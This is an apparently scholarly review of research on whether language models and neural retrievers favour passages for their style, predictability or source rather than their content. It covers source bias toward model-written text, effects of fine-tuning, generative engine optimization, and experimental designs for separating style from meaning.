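The models prefer the two formal styles to the two informal ones but show no preference within either pair. Much of the effect comes from birth dates. Without them, the average preference for newspapers over novels falls to 59.9 and that for good spelling to 55.7.

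Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements in the style of a novel, such as a birthday "on the unforgettable day of" a date, to check whether the plain test statements had favored newspapers by resembling their prose. Newspapers still had the advantage, with an average score of 64.8. But the score for birth dates dropped from 80.1 to 57.0, while that for the person's main subject rose from 63.7 to 83.5. The averages are thus more dependable than the score for any single kind of fact.

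Other models had the same preferences to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B, an open English model, preferred newspapers to social media by 77.3 to 22.7, and two Chinese models tested in Chinese did so by smaller margins (57.2 and 60.1 for newspapers). The preference for good spelling scored between 53.3 and 58.8 in these three models. Within the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspapers more strongly.

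But the templates differ in more than formality. The newspaper sentence reports a date and place directly, while the novel's version says Paris gave birth to "a person destined to make a mark". Llama 2 also learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles when nothing contradicted those facts. Its preference could therefore partly reflect how easily it extracts facts from each style, rather than a judgement about which style is reliable.

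### Agreement with other texts

Li and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because a model learns which features mark texts that agree with the rest of its training data, and gives more weight to texts with those features. They tested this with a feature that had no earlier associations, the names of invented newspapers. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of two groups, A and B.

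For some people, the training data contained one biography from each group and several neutral ones that supported one side or the other. For the rest, it contained only the two contradictory biographies, and the researchers measured the preference on these people alone. When the neutral biographies supported the two groups equally, the score stayed near 50. As the balance shifted towards group A, up to nine to one, the score rose for all five kinds of fact. The model had learned from the first set of people which newspapers the neutral biographies tended to support, and had applied this to the people without neutral biographies.

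The model could do the same when every biography named the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. It couldn't have relied on a particular name. *Taken out of context* (2023) had found something similar with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that made conflicting claims about fictitious chatbots. The fine-tuned model learned to follow the outlet whose claims more often matched the other training examples.

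Li and colleagues then compared newspapers and novels again. Without any supporting texts, the model preferred the newspaper facts. That preference disappeared when the supporting texts backed both styles equally, and reversed when they favoured the novels by nine to one. This is the paper's best evidence for the learned view. The supporting texts had neutral wording, so the preference could reverse without novels becoming more common or more predictable than newspapers.

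The experiment shows that agreement with other texts can create, erase and reverse a preference during fine-tuning, but not that pretraining created the original preference this way. Li and colleagues note that they lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on altered data. The experiment also tested what a model learns from its training texts, and a model may treat a passage in its prompt differently.

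### Learning from relevance labels

Researchers suspected early on that training labels influenced which prose retrievers favor. *ABNIRML* (2020) compared formal and informal versions of sentences from Yahoo Answers and found that some neural rankers ranked the formal ones higher, though two of them did so for entertainment questions but not for family ones. The paper offered two possible reasons. The people who label training data may choose formal answers more often, or the models may have learned to favor formal writing from the books and Wikipedia articles in BERT's pretraining data.

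A controlled experiment has since shown that labels are enough to create a preference. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) put the meaningless marker "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. Two small retrievers fine-tuned on this set had more trouble finding relevant documents without the marker than those with it, in a test where half of the relevant documents carried it. Retrievers trained on a balanced set had no such trouble, and neither did the word-matching method BM25.

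"[X]" gives a reader no information, so the preference can only have come from its association with the labels. This leaves open whether ordinary labels also favour some feature of prose, and whether model-written text has more of that feature.

### Source bias before and after fine-tuning

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Each dataset paired human-written passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2. Five of the retrievers had been fine-tuned for relevance, five were general-purpose models that turn text into vectors, and three had been trained without relevance labels.

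Their measure looks at the first five results. A result in position i has a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + i), so higher positions count for more, and the measure is

ΔNDSR@5 = human-written share of the weight − model-written share of the weight

ΔNDSR@5 runs from −1, if all five results are model-written, to 1, if all are human-written. If model-written passages take the first two places and human-written ones the next three, their weights total 1.63 and 1.32, so ΔNDSR@5 is (1.32 − 1.63) ÷ 2.95, or −0.11.

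That is about the average for the five relevance-tuned retrievers, which ranged from −0.099 to −0.115. All five had negative results on all 14 datasets. Results for the other retrievers varied. Among the general-purpose models, GTE favoured model-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12. SimCSE, which builds on BERT but was trained without relevance labels, favoured human-written text on 13.

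These retrievers differ in many ways, so the more telling experiment took the three without relevance labels and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO:

| Retriever | ΔNDSR@5 on MS MARCO | Average of 14 datasets | Datasets that shifted towards model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.280 → 0.012 | 0.019 → −0.066 | 11 |
| E5 | 0.094 → −0.044 | −0.020 → −0.107 | 10 |
| SimCSE | 0.384 → −0.053 | 0.167 → −0.089 | 13 |

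On MS MARCO itself, fine-tuning removed nearly all of Contriever's preference for human-written text but didn't reverse it. In eight of the 42 cases, the score moved the other way or closer to zero, and in all eight the retriever had already favoured model-written text before fine-tuning. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever's score went from −0.273 to −0.004. Fine-tuning thus seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for model-written text, whether they started out favouring human-written text or favouring model-written text more strongly.

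The bias isn't specific to MS MARCO, since a retriever trained only on labels from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries answered from Wikipedia, had an average of −0.263. Length was another possible explanation, because Llama 2's versions were usually shorter than the originals and retrievers often favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with rewrites longer than the originals, the bias of the relevance-tuned retrievers shrank, often by a lot, but 64 of the 70 results were still negative.

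### How a style can enter the score

Labels can cause this only if relevant passages differ from the rest in some of the same ways that model-written passages differ from human-written ones. Huang and colleagues found that, on MS MARCO, perplexity was 0.21 standard deviations lower in passages labelled relevant than in the rest of the collection, and 0.27 standard deviations lower in model-written passages than in their human originals. Both kinds of passage also used slightly rarer words.

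They found another parallel in the retrievers' vectors. They subtracted the vector of a non-relevant passage from that of a relevant one to get an arrow from "not relevant" to "relevant", then averaged many of these arrows to get a general direction. They found the direction from human-written to model-written text in the same way. On most datasets, the two directions were closer to each other than random directions would be. When the researchers randomly flipped the arrows between human and model versions, none of 1,000 attempts produced as close a match. Individual passages can differ, and the arrow for one passage from the FEVER dataset pointed the opposite way.

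A theoretical argument explains why training would use such a difference. In contrastive training, the retriever learns to pick the relevant passage out of a group. Given unlimited data and complete flexibility, the best possible score for a passage compares how common it is among relevant and non-relevant passages for the query. This comparison splits into two parts, plus a constant for each query:

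score = log [P(content | relevant) ÷ P(content | not relevant)] + log [P(style | content, relevant) ÷ P(style | content, not relevant)]

Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of those labelled relevant are polished, compared with 40% of the others. The second part then adds log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, to the score of a polished passage and subtracts 0.41 from the score of an unpolished one. If polish is equally common in both groups, the second part is zero.

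This argument attributes the preference to the training examples, whereas the theorem of Wang and colleagues derives it from the similarity between word prediction and retrieval. The argument requires a difference in style that remains when the query and content are held constant. The perplexity figures don't establish one, because they compare relevant passages with the whole collection, and relevant passages may be more predictable partly because they cover more familiar subjects.

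### Two corrections and their cost

If the contrast between relevant and non-relevant passages teaches the bias, choosing different non-relevant passages should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers in three ways:

| Non-relevant passages in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Ranking quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages labelled relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one hard example per query | −0.097 | 0.493 |
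| Hard examples only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

A hard example is a passage that a search method ranks highly for the query although nobody has labelled it relevant. NDCG@5 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a retriever puts relevant passages near the top. When both sides of the contrast came from passages labelled relevant, the average bias fell by about three quarters compared with the standard mixture in the second row, and quality fell from 0.493 to 0.475. Some bias remained that the average doesn't show, such as −0.182 on TREC-COVID.

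Passages relevant to other queries are usually easy to reject, so the smaller bias could result from easier training. To check, the researchers used BM25 to find hard examples among the passages labelled relevant to other queries. The bias was again −0.023, with a quality of 0.478. Training with hard examples thus produced little bias when those examples came from the same pool as the relevant passages, which supports the researchers' explanation.

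The second correction works on a finished retriever. It removes from each passage's vector v the part that lies along n, the direction from human-written to model-written text:

corrected v = v − (v · n) n

If v is (3, 4) and n is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). To avoid fitting n to the dataset under test, Huang and colleagues estimated it from 1,100 pairs of passages in the other datasets. The average bias fell from −0.106 to −0.014 for ANCE, but only from −0.099 to −0.067 for DRAGON. The reductions for the other three relevance-tuned retrievers were between these two. In a comparison on five datasets, their method left 51% of the original bias, while Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction left 65%. Huang and colleagues' method also reduced a preference for text by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 cases.

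The paper does not report how removing n affects retrieval quality, which could suffer because the direction may contain useful information about content as well as style. Since n is defined as the difference between model-written and human-written text, removing it should reduce source bias whatever caused the bias, so the training experiment is better evidence about the cause.

A bias can be corrected without making retrieval worse. Cheng and Amiri (2025) addressed a different gap in *EqualizeIR*, the difference in performance between linguistically simple and complex queries. They trained a weak model to pick up the linguistic shortcuts in the data, then used it to steer the main retriever away from them. This narrowed the gap and improved retrieval overall.

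### Which prose retrievers favour

The learned preference depends on more than formality. In *Writing Style Matters* (2024), Hongliu Cao had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, then used retrievers to rank each passage and its rewrites by similarity to a Google query. Among rewrites about as long as the original, informal text with emojis and slang ranked lowest. Among longer rewrites, friendly text with anecdotes and emotive text with metaphors ranked lowest. But the most formal rewrites didn't rank first. Most of the newer retrievers preferred the Wikipedia original, and two preferred a "clear and simple" version.

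Some of these rankings may reflect content rather than style. Adding personal anecdotes puts new material into a passage and dilutes the answer. The emoji style avoids the problem of added length, so its low rank is better evidence about style. But most retrievers ranked the emoji version first when the query was also in emoji style, which wouldn't happen if they had a fixed trust in edited prose.

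Other findings by Cao point to fine-tuning. Two retrievers built on the same language model, Mistral-7B, differed greatly in how much style affected their rankings, so the underlying model can't explain the difference. Of all the retrievers tested, the only two that preferred clear and simple text were also the only two fine-tuned on data written by language models. They may have learned the style of that data.

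Valentini and colleagues found that neural retrievers favour a certain kind of document as well as a style. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's vector, without any query, whether someone had labelled it relevant. In a collection of Stack Exchange answers, high-scoring documents mostly explained concepts, while low-scoring ones were mostly step-by-step guides. On Wikipedia, comprehensive paragraphs scored above brief fragments. Three neural retrievers found high-scoring documents more easily than low-scoring ones, even when the documents were matched on features such as length. The gap was much smaller for BM25.

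How datasets are built can explain such preferences. In MIRACL, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, people wrote the queries after reading the first 100 words of an article, so the relevant passage was often an introduction, which names its subject and can stand alone. Later paragraphs full of "he" and "it" were rarely labeled relevant, however useful they were to a reader. Valentini and colleagues regard their results on real datasets as suggestive, because they controlled the cause only in the experiment with the planted marker.

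### Why perplexity could be a symptom

Supporters of this view can accept that retrievers rank low-perplexity text higher. Polished, self-contained prose tends to be easy to predict, and it also resembles the passages that people label relevant. If a retriever learns to score polished prose higher, its scores will correlate with perplexity even though it doesn't use predictability directly.

If the preference for predictable text came from word prediction itself, a retriever built on BERT should show it before receiving any relevance labels. But SimCSE favoured the less predictable human-written text on nearly every dataset until it was fine-tuned. If the preference is instead learned from labels, it should change with the training passages, as it did in the experiment with different non-relevant passages.

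This doesn't rule out a role for predictability. A retriever might learn from the labels to rely on predictability itself, in which case perplexity would be the immediate cause of the bias and the labels its origin. Huang and colleagues found only tiny correlations between perplexity and score, from −0.021 to −0.033 over about 57.6 million query-document pairs. But most of those documents differ in content, which would hide an effect of predictability between two versions of the same text.

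### When form is a good guide

Trusting form is reasonable if form predicts reliability and the model has nothing better to go on. Suppose 80% of claims in edited prose are correct and 60% of those in careless prose, and that two sources contradict each other so that exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the edited source is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

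A model that ignored style would lose useful information. Search engines can also benefit from using style. As Valentini and colleagues point out, badly formatted commercial pages are unlikely to answer most queries, and earlier systems saved storage by discarding low-quality passages with little loss of accuracy.

The same habit misleads when two texts have the same content. The style of a rewrite adds no evidence about the claim, so a retriever that ranks the polished version higher does so only because of the editing. When a careful tone required an editor, it was some evidence that someone had checked the facts, but language models can now give a false claim the same tone with almost no effort.

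A document's form can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need a short practical guide that a retriever has learned to rank below a general explanation of plumbing. The retriever's training labels under-represent such guides, so the lower rank is weak evidence that the guide is less useful.

Agreement with other texts, which Li and colleagues consider the decisive signal, does not guarantee truth either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers mostly showed no preference for the correct ones when the false answers followed a coherent rule. People can also manufacture agreement by repeating a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory information attributed to different kinds of invented source. The models favoured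 governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible source reversed this preference.

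## The view that relevance outweighs wording

Supporters of the third view, that relevance and content matter far more than wording, can accept that wording has some effect. They expect the effect to be too small for models to favor plainer or smoother pages noticeably more often in ordinary use.

### Contested questions and real web pages

The founding result comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which studied which web pages sway a model when the pages disagree. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, such as "Are antidepressants more effective than placebo?" The researchers turned each question into a positive and a negative statement and took the top 20 Google results for each. GPT-4 and Claude Instant labelled every page as answering yes or no, and the researchers removed pages on which the two models disagreed.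 From each remaining page, they took the 512-token passage that the retriever TAS-B scored as closest to the question, and discarded pages whose best passage was not close enough. The set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

The model then received one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, without their web addresses or dates, and had to answer the question from these texts alone. Wan and colleagues presented every pair in both orders because models often favour a text for its position. A paragraph's win rate is the share of contests, across both orders, in which the model gives that paragraph's answer. For example, a "yes" paragraph with six opponents has 12 contests, and if the model answers yes in nine of them, its win rate is 75%. They calculated win rates only for paragraphs with at least five opponents.

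They compared the win rates with six properties of the paragraphs, in Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4:

| Property | Measure | Relation to win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Flesch-Kincaid grade | None in any model |
| Range of vocabulary | Number of different words | None in any model |
| Sentiment | A classifier's probability that the text is positive | Small, varying by model |
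| Perplexity | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Small, varying by model |
| Shared phrasing | Longest run of words shared with the question | Positive |
| Similarity to the question | Closeness of the TAS-B vectors | Strong in every model but GPT-4 |

Llama 2 slightly favoured paragraphs with low perplexity. The exception for GPT-4 means little, because that analysis covered only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. In a sample of 38, chance can produce correlations as large as 0.3 in either direction.

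TAS-B's similarity scores may also reflect some style, not only content, because TAS-B is one of the retrievers in which Wang and colleagues found source bias. Wan and colleagues' second experiment, in which they edited the paragraphs, doesn't have this problem.

### Edits to the paragraphs

The researchers changed the "yes" paragraphs in ten ways, mostly by instructing Claude Instant to edit them, and measured how each change affected the win rate. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each paragraph, which hardly alters its style or relevance. They counted an edit as helpful only if it raised the win rate more than this baseline did.

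Six edits concerned style or credibility. They added background information, scientific references or an invented author's contact details, or made the text more confident, technical or objective. Their effects ranged from neutral to negative compared with the baseline. The other four edits aimed at relevance and raised win rates substantially. One of them only added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself before the paragraph.

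Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility, such as references and a neutral tone. Their most informative edit is the prefix, which states that the paragraph is relevant but adds no argument or evidence. Since the paragraph is only as relevant as before, the models responded to wording that signals relevance. This result is awkward for the view that content matters more than wording.

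The tests of style are less clean because some edits changed more than style. Claude Instant was instructed to leave the content alone, but in a published example, its "objective" edit cut a passage on landline telephones to three sentences. The edit also weakened the claim that a landline is secure, "probably more secure than a cell phone", to the claim that landlines "may offer more secure communication". A weaker claim could lose contests however objective it sounds. Some style edits also moved the text away from the question's wording. The longest run of words shared with the question averaged 1.97 in the technical rewrites, the lowest of all ten edits, compared with 6.89 with the prefix. If shared words help a paragraph, losing them could hide a benefit of technical style.

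None of the edits simplified a paragraph, so the only evidence on readability is the lack of correlation with the Flesch-Kincaid grade in models from 2023.

Wan and colleagues also had models rate the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. A model's credibility rating of a text is therefore a poor guide to how much the text will influence its answers, and a preference found in one task may not appear in the other.

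### Real claims and retrieved evidence

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) looked for similar patterns in evidence about claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. They searched Google and Bing for evidence on 1,329 claims and used a reranker to select the most relevant paragraphs. Together with the fact-checkers' own summaries, these paragraphs produced 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two people labelled each pair for relevance and for whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

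Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, both small open models, judged each claim as "True", "False" or "None", first without the evidence and then with it. The measure, accumulated context usage (ACU), starts from the change in the probability P of each answer, scaled by the largest change possible in that direction:

- if P rose: change = (P with evidence − P without) ÷ (1 − P without)
- if P fell: change = (P with evidence − P without) ÷ P without

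ACU is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two answers the evidence does not support. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model moved away from the evidence. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and the probabilities of "True", "None" and "False" go from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The changes are −0.6, −0.5 and 0.57, so ACU is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.57) ÷ 3, or 0.56.

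Hagström and colleagues correlated ACU with many properties of the evidence, separately for supporting and refuting evidence. These included the Flesch reading ease score, which is related to the Flesch-Kincaid grade but is higher for easier texts, and perplexity under the tested models themselves. Wan and colleagues had calculated perplexity with a different model, GPT-2, so using the tested models is a more direct test of whether models favour text they can easily predict. On the real claims, the correlations for individual properties like these were small.

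But so were the correlations for word overlap between claim and evidence. These results support the view's claim about wording but not its claim about relevance. This may be partly because the paragraphs varied less in relevance, since the reranker had already picked the most relevant ones. On ConflictQA, an older dataset that relies partly on model-written evidence, overlap had the highest correlation of any property for supporting evidence.

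The source of the evidence mattered more. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suggest that this is because such articles address the claim directly, give several arguments and use assertive, to-the-point language. If so, style could have an effect in combination with other features, even though no single feature shows one. They also warn that their correlations can't establish causes.

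### Why a weak correlation can hide an effect

Both sets of correlations compare different documents, whose content varies far more than their wording does. Suppose a passage's influence on a model is the sum of a content score and a wording score that are unrelated to each other. Content scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and wording scores have one of 1 point. The correlation between wording and influence is then

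1 ÷ √(10² + 1²) = 0.10

Wording explains only 1% of the variation in influence. An experiment with 242 paragraphs, the number used for Llama 2, would probably miss an effect this small, because chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.13 in either direction in samples of that size.

Suppose someone rewrites a passage and raises its wording score by one point without changing its content. The rewrite then has more influence than the original, and a retriever that scored texts this way would always rank it higher. A consistent source bias can therefore exist alongside the tiny correlations between perplexity and score that Huang and colleagues found across millions of documents.

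The same one-point gain makes little difference when the competing passages have different content. The gap between two such passages has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so one extra point raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Content will therefore usually explain why one web page beat another, but wording still matters when choosing between drafts of the same page that differ only in wording.

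Wording can have a large effect even when the correlation is zero. For example, plain wording might add two points to a passage's influence, while plainly written pages lose two points on average because they contain less evidence. Plain and difficult pages would then win equally often, even though rewriting any one page in plain language would help it. Neither set of correlations rules this out, because neither holds content constant the way a meaning-preserving rewrite does.

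### The same evidence in other words

Two experiments have shown that models follow a claim more often when they receive it in several wordings. In the first, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's answer to a question from memory, then gave it a short statement of a different answer. The model had to choose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". A separate model checked that each statement meant the same as the new answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which models chose the new answer, for questions from Google users:

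| Model | One statement | The statement three times | The statement and two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 93.1 |

Paraphrases worked better than exact repetition in all six models, but for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 most of the gain came from repetition. For GPT-4, repeating the statement word for word added 33 points, and varying the words added another six. New details had much less effect on these two models. On a slightly smaller set of questions, GPT-4 switched to the new answer in 58.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 71.3% when given three sentences that supported it with extra information.

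The paraphrases contained no new information, so content alone can't explain these results. A model may treat differently worded statements as if they came from independent sources. Or having three wordings may make it more likely that one resembles the question or the answer option, which would fit Wan and colleagues' finding about shared phrasing. In either case, the experiment adds text to the evidence and doesn't compare two wordings of a single statement, so it can't show that models favour readable or predictable prose.

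The second experiment used whole paragraphs from the web. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested questions with 15,058 documents. The test gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer, either distinct documents or GPT-4o's rewrites of a single one. The rewrites changed the answer more often in all four models. A Gemini 2.5 model changed 75.6% of its answers with rewrites and 63.7% with distinct documents. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, the difference was 6.4 to 8.9 percentage points.

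Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have met before. But the two conditions also differ in who wrote the text. The distinct documents were ordinary web prose, most of which an automatic judge had rated as weak evidence, while GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. Repetition, polish or the choice of a strong original could each have produced part of the gap. Polish is probably not the main cause, since distinct documents worked better for Llama when there were only one or two, and the rewrites worked better only in larger numbers.

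The advantage of rewrites also shrank when the model first received one document on each side of the question. Models then changed their answers less often, and Llama gave less weight to redundant documents. Rewrites were still more persuasive for some smaller models. Repetition seems to matter most when nothing in the prompt contradicts the repeated claim.

### Rewriting pages for AI search

AI search engines answer questions by summarizing web pages and citing some of them. A small industry now advises website owners on how to write pages that these systems will cite. In *GEO*, the paper that named this practice generative engine optimization, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) tested nine kinds of rewrite. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random,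 and generated the answer again.

The main measure of a page's visibility is its share of the answer's words, counting only the sentences that cite the page and giving later sentences less weight. An unedited page averaged 19.3%. Improving its fluency raised this to 24.7%, a relative gain of 28%, and making it easier to understand raised it to 22.0%, a gain of 14%. Adding quotations raised it most, to 27.2%, but that changes the page's content.

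These gains are weaker evidence against the view that wording hardly matters than they look, because adding technical terms also raised visibility, to 22.7%, slightly more than simplifying the language did. Readability can't explain both gains, since the two edits should move it in opposite directions. In both cases, a language model rewrote the page, and it may have tidied the text or stated the main points more clearly whatever the instruction was. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to measure this effect, whereas Wan and colleagues used "Thanks for reading!" as a neutral edit.

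These results are also hard to reconcile with the relevance view. Adding more of the query's words to a page reduced its visibility to 17.7%, whereas the same kind of edit had raised win rates in Wan and colleagues' experiment. A model may use its sources differently when deciding a yes-or-no question than when writing a summary with citations.

The benefit of fluency also depended on competitors leaving their pages unchanged. When Aggarwal and colleagues improved the fluency of all five pages, each page's visibility changed by between −4.4% and +5.2%, depending on its Google rank.

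### Repeats on newer models

Later experiments found much smaller gains. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, repeated the rewrites on the same set of queries with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-plus as the answering models. They first used pages written by GPT-4o-mini, then tried human-written pages as well. The table compares average visibility, in per cent, with the original experiment:

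| Version of the page | Original experiment, GPT-3.5 | Human-written pages, repeat | Model-written, GPT-4o-mini | Model-written, Gemini | Model-written, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.3 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| More fluent | 24.7 | 20.2 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Easier to understand | 22.0 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| More technical terms | 22.7 | 19.1 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

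On human-written pages, fluency still helped, but by 1.5 points compared with 5.4 originally. Simplifying the language added 0.2 points. On model-written pages, every rewrite in the table reduced visibility.

Liu and Xu argue that rewriting helps a page that has stylistic gaps but harms one that is already fluent. We would expect something similar if models favour predictable text, since rewriting can't do much to lower the perplexity of a model's own prose. But rewriting may also remove useful content, and this loss would be easier to see on a page that was already fluent. When Liu and Xu optimised thirteen features of a page together, statistics and cited sources contributed most to visibility, and fluency sometimes reduced it.

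Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, used a different measure, the number of places by which a page moves up in the order of citations. They tested product recommendations and question answering, with more than 1,900 queries in six domains. For comparison, they also moved the unedited page to the front of the model's prompt. These are the average gains with GPT-4o-mini:

| Domain | More fluent | Simpler language | Unedited, placed first |
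|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| News | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Debate | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.54 |

None of the gains from fluency or simpler language was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, both rewrites moved retail products down by more than 0.4 places. Every other edit in the experiment also moved them down, so the drop may have come from rewriting itself rather than from either style.

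Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the original paper's to the original paper's measure, since a page can take up more of the answer without being cited any earlier. They also say that the original results, when adjusted for position, are consistent with their own, but the published figures don't support this. Fluent pages had 25.1% of the words before the adjustment and 24.7% after it, compared with 19.5% and 19.3% for unedited pages, so nearly all of the gain remained. The change of model is another likely reason for the difference, since Liu and Xu also found smaller gains with newer models and a measure much like the original one.

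*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, also concludes that relevance and the order of sources often matter most, and that general rules for rewriting transfer poorly. It rejects the popular claim that these methods generally increase visibility by 40%, because that figure is the best result on one measure in one set-up.

### Citations in working search engines

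Studies of commercial systems mostly agree that content matters, but they also find that other factors have an effect. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that citation was strongly associated with how well a page's content fitted the answer and whether other sources contained the same material. A commercial score of page quality was a comparatively poor predictor. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports controlled experiments on the models behind two commercial engines. Part of ChatGPT's preference for top-ranked sources came from their position alone, and brand names changed the order in line with the model's existing associations with those brands.

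The main finding against this view is the link Ma and colleagues reported between predictability and citation in Google's AI summaries. The cited pages were also more similar to one another in meaning, which is what selection by relevance would produce, so it is hard to tell from these data whether predictability or relevance explains the citations. Differences between websites also complicate such comparisons, because a well-known site may have both smoother prose and a better chance of citation. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises earlier studies of page optimisation for pooling pages from different sites without allowing for those differences.

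The large effect of position doesn't by itself support the relevance view. Puerto and colleagues moved randomly chosen pages to the front, and those pages did better without becoming more relevant. In a working search engine, a retriever usually decides the order, and retrievers can favour one wording over another when the meaning is the same. A retriever's small preference for polished prose could put a polished page first, and the answering model might then cite that page early because of its position, even if the model itself had no such preference.

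## How to test whether a preference follows meaning or style

If a model favors plainly written passages over formal ones, the plain wording may be the cause. But the plain passages may also state different facts, or the model used to simplify them may have improved them in other ways. Experimenters have five main designs for separating these explanations. The weakest is a correlation across documents, and the strongest varies content and style independently.

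### Comparing different documents

Wan and colleagues used the weakest design, correlating each web page's Flesch-Kincaid grade with its win rate. This needs no rewriting and uses texts as people wrote them, so it can show whether plain pages do better in practice, but not why. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which very negative texts also have more typos. Comparing the average scores of negative and positive texts would then count the penalty for typos as a penalty for negativity, and collecting more data wouldn't help.

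A correlation can still count against an explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a language model judge that chose between answers in English and Chinese. The judge's preferences had a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Even at the same difference in perplexity, it was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so perplexity can't fully explain its preferences.

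### Comparing two wordings of one text

A paired design compares two wordings of the same text, so the subject and evidence should be the same in both. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers, lower for 6%, and the same for the rest.

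Comparing two rewrites by the same model is better than comparing an original with a rewrite, because any general benefit of rewriting should apply to both. The weakness of this experiment is that adding hedges (expressions of uncertainty) can change meaning. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals. In one sample passage, a method that worked "while preserving" a paper's content became one that worked "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. Adding hedges to the confident versions comes closest to changing their content, and it also had the clearest effect. It significantly lowered scores from all three reviewers tested, whereas removing words that express certainty had a significant effect with only one.

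A model's scores also vary when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. Each model reviewed each of ten papers ten times, and the standard deviation of its scores for the same paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's average scores for the confident and cautious versions differed by only about 0.2 points, which would be too small to detect with a handful of papers.

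A second pair of rewrites imitated native and non-native academic English, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. To check whether their test could have detected one, Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed three reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. These reviewers then preferred the native versions by ratios between 2.2 to 1 and 6.8 to 1. This check, called a positive control, makes the null result more informative.

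### Adding a neutral edit

A model's output can change after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions before and after they swapped the patient's gender. The swap changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of bias.

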